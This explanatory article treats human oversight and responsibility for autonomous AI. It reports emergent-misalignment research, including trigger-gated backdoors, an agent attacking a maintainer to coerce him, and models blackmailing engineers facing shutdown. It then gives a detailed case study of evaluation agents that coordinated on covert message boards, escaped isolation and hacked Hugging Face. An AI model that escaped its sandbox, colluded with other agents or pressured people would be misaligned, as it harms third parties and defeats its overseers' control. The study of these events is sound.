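# Human oversight and accountability for autonomous AI systems whose behaviour nobody chose

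## Autonomous systems, emergent behaviour and the people who answer for them

An autonomous AI system chooses and takes its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A software agent asked to fix a bug may read files, run programs, search the web and write to strangers before anyone checks its work. Such systems sometimes do things that no designer, owner or user chose, and some of these cause harm. In 2026, for example, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engineers and management researchers study human oversight, which means watching a system, judging its actions, and correcting or stopping it when needed. Philosophers and lawyers study who must answer when harm happens anyway. The two subjects are connected because it is hard to justify blaming a supervisor who had no real chance of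 seeing trouble coming.

When applied to AI systems, "autonomous" has its engineering meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes, in computer science the word means only that a machine can carry out complex tasks for long periods without human help. Such a machine need not have free will or a mind. Moral philosophy uses the word differently, to describe a person who acts on motives that are authentically their own.

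### How training leaves the means open

In a conventional program, somebody wrote down the steps. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software Florida and Texas use to decide who qualifies for public benefits. Programmers turned policy into rules, and when the software failed, it was usually because somebody had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy while coding it. An investigator can look for the faulty rule, and perhaps for the person who wrote it.

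The developer of a learning system instead supplies examples or tasks, a way of scoring the results, and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise the score. The developer decides what counts as success but not how the system achieves it. Amazon, for instance, trained a recruitment system on ten years of résumés, and the system learned to mark down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Nobody programmed this bias, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that no single rule inside the system contained it.

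Large language models first learn from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a much smaller set of examples to fit them for their job. An agent adds tools and a loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next action. A supervisor who checks outputs one at a time learns rather little about this process.

### Where unchosen behaviour comes from

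Emergent behaviour is behaviour that no person specified or selected. It can arise from training, from the situation a system encounters, or from interactions between systems.

The best-known case of a model learning unintended behaviour in training comes from Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised the Nazis and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to someone tired of her husband, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions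 and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a higher rate, about 50%, for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with the values or goals that people meant a system to have.

The control experiments described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* are as important as the headline figure. One model received the same requests with secure code in the answers, and another received the same insecure answers after requests that asked for them as teaching material. Neither model's behaviour changed in the same way. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and what the data implied about its purpose seems to have mattered too. In another version,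 the insecure code appeared only after a particular trigger in the user's text. The finished model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed the model as safe.

Other kinds of training can cause the same broad change as insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model saw no sample answers and received only scores, which were higher for wrong advice. Even data with no malicious content may be enough. In the experiments in *Position* (2026), a critique of the field's standards of evidence, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones.

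Researchers still dispute why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour so broadly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think the cause is personas that the model learns to imitate from the text it is first trained on, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. They separated GPT-4o's internal activity into interpretable features and found that one, a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Further training on 200 harmless examples also undid the effect of training on insecure code.

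In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a comparable structure in a smaller open model before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also found that presenting the insecure code as teaching material did not lower the rate of bad answers, so that part of the original finding may not hold for every model.

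Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the view that these models take on a villainous persona. Changing only the format of the training data cut the effect by 52.5% on average. They also identified the internal pattern that accompanied misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model got worse, which would be odd if both had taken on the same persona. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, regard the cause as open, partly because researchers on each side have used different data and models. Across eight models and thirteen training datasets, they found models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment that misbehaved in quite different ways.

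An agent's situation can also produce behaviour nobody chose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Such behaviour can arise without anyone putting blackmail or bullying into the training data. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests where the model faced shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to the fact that nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so models acting as agents fell back on patterns learned in pretraining from dramatic stories about AIs.

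The last source of behaviour nobody chose is interaction between systems. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game in random pairs. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten and scored if its partner picked the same one. It could see only its own last five rounds and had no information that it belonged to a group. Whole populations still settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. In a version with two letters, the copies had no preference at the start, but their populations came to favour one letter, and this bias appeared by a copy's third round. The stakes were trivial, but an inspector who tested each copy alone would not have found the bias.

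### What nobody chose and what nobody could have expected

Much of the dispute about responsibility arises because people confuse "nobody chose it" with "nobody could have expected it". The first claim concerns what people intended, while the second concerns what they could have known. The second means little unless it specifies who could not have expected the harm, at what time, and how precisely the harm is being described.

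Before publishing their findings, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. A firm that produced a misaligned model in this way in 2024 could therefore fairly have said that nobody saw it coming, but a firm that did so in 2026 could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older parallel, in which a programmer released an early computer worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. People might have accepted his surprise as an excuse then, but they would not now.

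Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a given model on given data would raise a given kind of misconduct. Leading AI models, when simply asked, did about as well as guessing, which scores 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A purpose-built forecaster that combined an AI's reading of the training data with the record of earlier training runs reached 69.7%. So a developer with good records can know something about the likely effects of training that an outsider cannot, but will still be wrong about three times in ten. The test also measured misconduct by multiple-choice answers, which are only a proxy for what a system does in use.

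Li and colleagues go further and call emergent misalignment predictable. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the closer a question lay to the training data in the untrained model's internal representation, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). A developer could use this to predict which questions will go badly after harmful training, but not to find out whether an innocent-looking dataset is harmful, which a careful developer would most like to know.

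How specifically the harm is described matters at least as much to whether it was foreseeable. No one could have predicted that a particular agent would write a particular attack on a particular programmer, but it is now very safe to predict that an agent with broad permissions will sometimes do something its owner would have forbidden. People who call such harm unforeseeable are usually thinking of the specific act, while those who disagree are thinking of the general kind of harm.

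### Oversight and control

Human oversight usually takes one of three forms. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong, which is a case of reactive oversight. In anticipatory oversight, people set in advance the rules, values and limits under which the system works, and revise them after inspection.

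*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) sets out what approval, monitoring and preset limits each need to work. Approval achieves little if the process leaves no room for the approver's judgement. (A system that waits for approval of everything is also no longer autonomous, so a firm using agents has to reserve approval for certain steps, such as payments.) Monitoring works only if the person doing it understands the system and has time to act. A car's fuel-injection controller runs too fast for that, and even the people who maintain a large program may not understand the effects of an AI model's changes to it. Preset limits suit an aircraft's automatic flight guidance, which crews may use only within stated altitudes, speeds and weather. They depend on a known system in a known setting, but neither is known when an agent operates freely on the internet.

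Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control. Control acts on a system before or during its operation and aims to prevent failures, as a speed limiter does. Oversight in their strict sense is the work of governing and reviewing: detecting failures, repairing them, and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. A board of directors that reads every incident report but cannot stop the system has oversight without control, and it will not prevent failures until it gains that power. Under this distinction, setting an agent's limits in advance is control, though writers on law and policy often call it oversight.

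### Responsibility and the forms of liability

Suppose a café delivers lunches with a robot that plans its own route. The robot swerves on a crowded pavement and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The question "Who is responsible?" could mean several things.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that the person helped cause the outcome, could know what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. If the harm seems to call for blame but nobody at the café or the manufacturer meets these conditions, there is a responsibility gap.

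Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The café's owner might have to explain to the city why the robot was out in the lunchtime crowd, and the city might accept the explanation. Answerability is a duty to give reasons to the people harmed and respond to them, and it may hold even if the café did nothing wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that once someone is found liable, everyone else escapes responsibility, whereas accountability applies to all who had a part. This is a serious worry when many people each contributed a little to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

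Liability itself comes in several forms, and the robot can illustrate all of them.

- **Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian would have to show that the café did less than a careful business would have done, say by ignoring earlier reports of swerving, and that this led to an injury of a foreseeable kind.
- **Strict liability** does not depend on fault. Under such a rule the café pays because its robot hurt someone, however careful it was. Courts have traditionally kept rules of this sort for special hazards such as explosives and wild animals.
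- **Product liability** falls mainly on the manufacturer of a defective product. The pedestrian would have to show that the robot was defective, for instance because its design made swerving likely or its instructions left out a warning. On design and warnings American courts often ask what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, which brings the test close to negligence.
- **Vicarious liability** makes one party pay for the wrong of another who acts for it. If a human courier on the café's staff had carelessly knocked the pedestrian over, the café would owe damages although its own conduct was faultless. A robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so a court could not apply the rule to it without some stretching.

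The difference between choosing and expecting matters most in negligence. Careless people seldom choose the harm they cause, so it is no defence that nobody chose the swerve, though it may be a complete defence that nobody could have expected a swerve.

There are five positions on what to do about this. Some people think that learning machines leave a real gap in responsibility, because nobody controls or foresees their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. Their direct opponents think there is always someone we can require to answer. A third group thinks that engineers and organisations can design systems for human control, so that the system responds to human reasons and at least one person understands it well enough to answer for it. Some lawyers consider existing law enough, and others want new liability rules. The five groups disagree about whether human overseers can catch behaviour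 that nobody planned, whether an injured person can prove negligence, defect or intent, and who answers when the harm arises from interactions between several systems or firms.

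## A case from 2026: OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in an isolated environment with no internet access. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated, escaped the environment, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this, and nobody there realised they had until 20 July.

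Most of what the public knows about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who knew what at OpenAI has had no outside check.

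### The test and the missing safeguards

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it took another route. OpenAI has not published the exact wording of these instructions, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

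Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, an unintended result of how the benchmark was built. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI also allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

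These agents lacked several protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement, on 21 July, that it had left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible reason, since a model that keeps getting blocked will look weaker than it is.

It is a much weaker reason for having no monitors, because a monitor that only watches would not have lowered any agent's score. OpenAI already had AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of trouble, but it used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and some training runs, and not on these evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's post accompanying the technical report, estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But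 OpenAI had expanded and revised its monitoring by then, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors it had in early July would have done.

### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, while OpenAI was still training the research model, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them.

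Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what the team did with the information. The delay may have affected the model as well as the response, because OpenAI kept training the research model while the board and the unauthorised internet access were available.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, saying it was unnecessary. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The staff may have thought that a hacking test was bound to set off a security alarm, and that the activity was still confined to OpenAI's own systems.

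The agents carried on, and late on 4 July they overloaded the service until it went down. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and reported a flaw to the vendor. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI, although staff had seen it in May and again in June. They dealt with a compromised piece of software but did not address the fact that agents that should have had no contact were helping one another break the rules. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

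### The break-in and the harm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

OpenAI at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

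Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

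Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also used four accounts on other services and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. Nobody was physically injured. The losses were of confidentiality, working time and money, which the law treats differently from physical injury.

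### Who connected the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but states that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

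Two days later, a security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led its staff to the agents. At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack themselves. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

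### What the training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a high reward. In another, an agent's tools could not do what the task required, so it gave itself wider powers over the machine, and it was also rewarded. These rewards were unintentionally teaching the model that breaking out of a task's limits could earn a reward.

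During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents began to probe systems beyond their task more often, and serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also became more frequent. OpenAI concludes only that the rewards may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. That caution seems right, since the company reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

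OpenAI also admits that it responded too slowly, though its two accounts of 26 August word this differently. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post says they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI comes close to admitting that staff fell short of what it expected of them, whereas "could" implies that they missed an opportunity.

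### Who contributed, and what they knew

No one in the table below chose the break-in, but each made a choice or had information that bore on whether it happened. The grouping is partly a reconstruction, because OpenAI has not named individuals and some people may have belonged to more than one group.

| Who | Their part | What they knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who set the training rewards | Rewarded success at tasks, and trained the research model for persistence and collaboration | They knew that models often score points in unintended ways. OpenAI found these particular cases only afterwards. |
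| Staff who designed the evaluation | Used a test with many unsolved tasks, allowed very long reasoning, and left safeguards off | They knew the filters were off. OpenAI has not made clear whether they knew how many tasks might be impossible. |
| Staff who ran the infrastructure | Gave supposedly separate agents access to the same software service | They had tested the environment and thought it was isolated. They did not know about the flaws in the software. |
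| The internal team in May | Saw the early signs; OpenAI has not disclosed what it did next | They knew that an agent was using the message board and that some agents had forbidden internet access. |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Advised that the evaluation could continue | They knew about the message board, the movement through the network, and the link to ExploitGym. |
| Responders and their leaders, 5–7 July | Repaired the service before the evaluations resumed | They knew about the administrator-level takeover. The leaders did not know about the message board. |
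| Senior managers | Ran a company that had no reasoning monitors on these tests and no firm procedure for halting them | OpenAI describes reports to executives only after it had discovered the scale of the incident. |

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI has not said who decided where the monitors would run, or who approved the restart on 7 July. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop an evaluation and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear. Under the new rules, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

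People outside OpenAI contributed too. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident, but its creators had no part in running the test at OpenAI. The vendor of the software service had sold a product with undiscovered flaws. Hugging Face had flaws of its own, and some of its users had left their credentials where anyone on the internet could find them. It would be harsh to blame most of these people, but the attack as it unfolded depended on all of them.

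By the end of June, two groups of OpenAI employees had seen agents doing things that the company had tried to prevent, and one group had linked the activity to the evaluation that later led to the break-in. This knowledge is damaging to OpenAI, even though nothing it has published suggests that anyone there expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Whether the harm was legally foreseeable is a separate question.

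### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

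The tests involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for AI companies. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed at the time, GovTech reports. The incidents took place between April and July, and Anthropic temporarily halted AI training in response, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

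Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta said the cause was a configuration mistake by its contractor, Irregular, that inadvertently gave the model internet access. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news agency report in the Cyprus Mail, so the public has only Meta's account of how the two firms divided the work. In OpenAI's case, one company employed the people who trained the model, ran the test and answered the alarms. In Meta's case, a developer and a contractor split those jobs, so each could blame the other.

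## The view that learning machines leave a gap in responsibility

Some philosophers think learning machines create real responsibility gaps. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel there should be and how much the leading theories allow them to assign to anyone. These philosophers are mainly concerned with fairness. They think it is unjust to blame people for something they could neither predict nor control, however much the victim wants someone to blame.

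### Matthias's argument from control

Andreas Matthias named the view in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals give operators control by setting out what the machines will do. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, we blame the user, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes we blame nobody. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

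Now suppose the vehicle learns. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, chooses its route from these records, and drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. Matthias's general argument runs roughly as follows:

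1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the maker's hands.
3. The operator cannot predict this either, and often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has better information than the operator.
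4. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold either the maker or the operator responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to face the gap.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers liability as well as blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but not what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This concession is important because it lets us blame people for putting a risky machine into use even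 when we cannot blame them for what it did on a particular occasion.

### From coder to creator

Matthias thinks programmers lost control gradually. A programmer who writes ordinary code line by line can inspect, explain and correct every instruction, so any error is their own. An expert system draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. Its programmer no longer controls the order in which the system applies them, but can still read each rule and fix a bad one.

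A neural network has no rules to read, so the programmer can only check its behaviour by testing it. With reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, the machine also keeps learning while in use. It tries different actions, some of them bad, and adjusts itself according to the results, so its maker could not prevent every mistake without also preventing it from learning.

In genetic programming, a computer produces programs by a process modelled on evolution, so the programmer does not even write the code that finally runs. Autonomous agents distance programmers further from the result, because they act where their makers cannot see them, and the makers may not discover a fault until much later. By then the programmer has become a "creator of 'software organisms'", and much of the lost control has passed to the environment where the machine operates.

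Parts of this account fit current systems better than others. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use, which is impossible with a lift that never stops learning. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its inputs and the other agents it interacts with, and no developer can test every combination.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

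In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asks who would be guilty if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. The machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

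The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. Officers who order artillery fire are responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow thinks the same may hold for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

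That leaves the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine's suffering would have to matter to us enough that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If one did, we should care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

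Sparrow adds the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people when no one can be responsible treats them like vermin. He therefore concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic. Sparrow says that requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a time, but that combat is becoming too fast for human approval and an enemy can attack the communication links.

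Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the commander is not fully in control, but the child is too young to be morally responsible. Machines might likewise be too independent for us to blame their commanders, yet not developed enough for us to blame the machines themselves. The comparison is helpful but does not entirely favour Sparrow, because many people would hold a commander who armed children responsible for the killings that followed, not just for recruiting the children.

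Sparrow's argument is also hard to apply to today's software agents. It concerns machines that act on ends of their own, which takes much more than autonomy in the engineering sense, and he leaves open whether machines will ever have that stronger autonomy. Without it, the officer's position is much closer to that of someone firing artillery.

### Danaher's retribution gap

John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates the question of who should pay from that of who deserves punishment. He thinks the law can settle who should pay through strict liability, vicarious liability or a social insurance fund, but none of these makes anyone deserve punishment.

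Danaher starts from the claim that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and that many philosophers and lawyers think they are right to do so. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, even if they are safer than people at each task. People will therefore want to punish the robots or those who made them, but often neither will deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

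To support the psychological claim, he cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other studies suggest that people, including some who say they care more about deterrence, match punishment to blameworthiness. He also points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not satisfied with fines on banks.

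The claim that nobody deserves punishment depends on a demanding standard. Danaher requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. He thinks the makers of a learning robot will often be guilty of none of these, and if a large team built it, each member may have only a small share of the blame. He also thinks it would be unfair to call the release of a highly autonomous machine reckless if the designers could not reasonably have expected its behaviour. He is more open to making senior managers accept responsibility in advance, as military commanders do, and allows that this might close the gap.

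It is a little odd to call this a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody who deserves it is escaping, and a strict retributivist should have no complaint. Danaher accepts this point but worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied desire to punish, and especially that they will look for scapegoats. A company might even design robots to attract blame, since people in one study assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it was more autonomous. The problem therefore depends partly on how people react, and *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind that reaction.

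### Four different gaps

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that blame, or culpability, is only one of four forms of responsibility that AI can undermine.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Unpredictable systems; many firms and agencies that each affect the car's behaviour |
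| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | Opaque models; commercial secrecy; long chains of decisions |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A state uses a contractor's software to allocate benefits, and the contractor cannot or will not explain its mistakes | Outsourcing; a shift of discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts |
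| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that reducing a product's bad effects is not her job | Business and engineering culture; poor training; pressure from superiors |

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Suppose a diagnostic system wrongly diagnoses a woman with cancer, and she has an operation she did not need. A no-fault fund can compensate her, but her doctor still may not be able to explain the diagnosis. A technical tool might later reconstruct how the system reached it, but if nobody could have predicted the error, there may still be no one to blame. Neither the fund nor the tool would necessarily make the developer more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company can easily afford compensation.

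*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, openly addresses only the gaps in culpability and public accountability. It would use records of what the agents did to establish which conduct caused a harm. Even perfect records would not ensure that engineers discuss the purpose of their work with one another or take responsibility for preventing the next accident.

But progress on one gap can sometimes help with another. If a manager knows that a car's behaviour is unpredictable and understands her duty to prevent harm, we can blame her for allowing the car on public roads. This is one reason Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject what they call Matthias's fatalism and recommend designing systems for meaningful human control. They also observe that large bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn.

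### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that the gap exists. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the members of a group of people and AI agents. Only members who contributed to the outcome can be responsible, no member's share can exceed what they could foresee, at least one member must have more than a trivial share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that, in their model, no division can meet all four conditions once the agents are sufficiently autonomous and people and agents influence one another in a loop.

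They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's by how often it acts outside what the supervisor would approve. The threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop, so for a loop of four it is 0.75. Roughly, if autonomy is 0.8, each of the four members can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Their shares then add up to no more than 0.8, so at least a fifth belongs to nobody.

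The theorem depends heavily on the condition that the shares add up to the whole. We already accept that nobody is responsible for some accidents, as with Matthias's technician and the sandstorm, so it is unclear why every division must meet this condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga also acknowledge that courts can hold several defendants liable together for a single harm without dividing it into shares. They tested their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, which supports the mathematics but cannot show how many real organisations are past the threshold.

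Anders Søgaard and Filippos Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, defend part of Matthias's argument. They note that the training of a neural network starts from random numbers, uses random batches of data, and ends at one of perhaps billions of possible solutions. They infer that we cannot separate its foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so developers must be responsible for all of them or none. (They nevertheless deny that AI creates a new gap, because they think the same is true of human actions.)

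This inference seems too strong. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability, yet careless people often cause accidents that were each unlikely. Chen and colleagues' forecaster also suggests that developers can sometimes tell which risks to expect.

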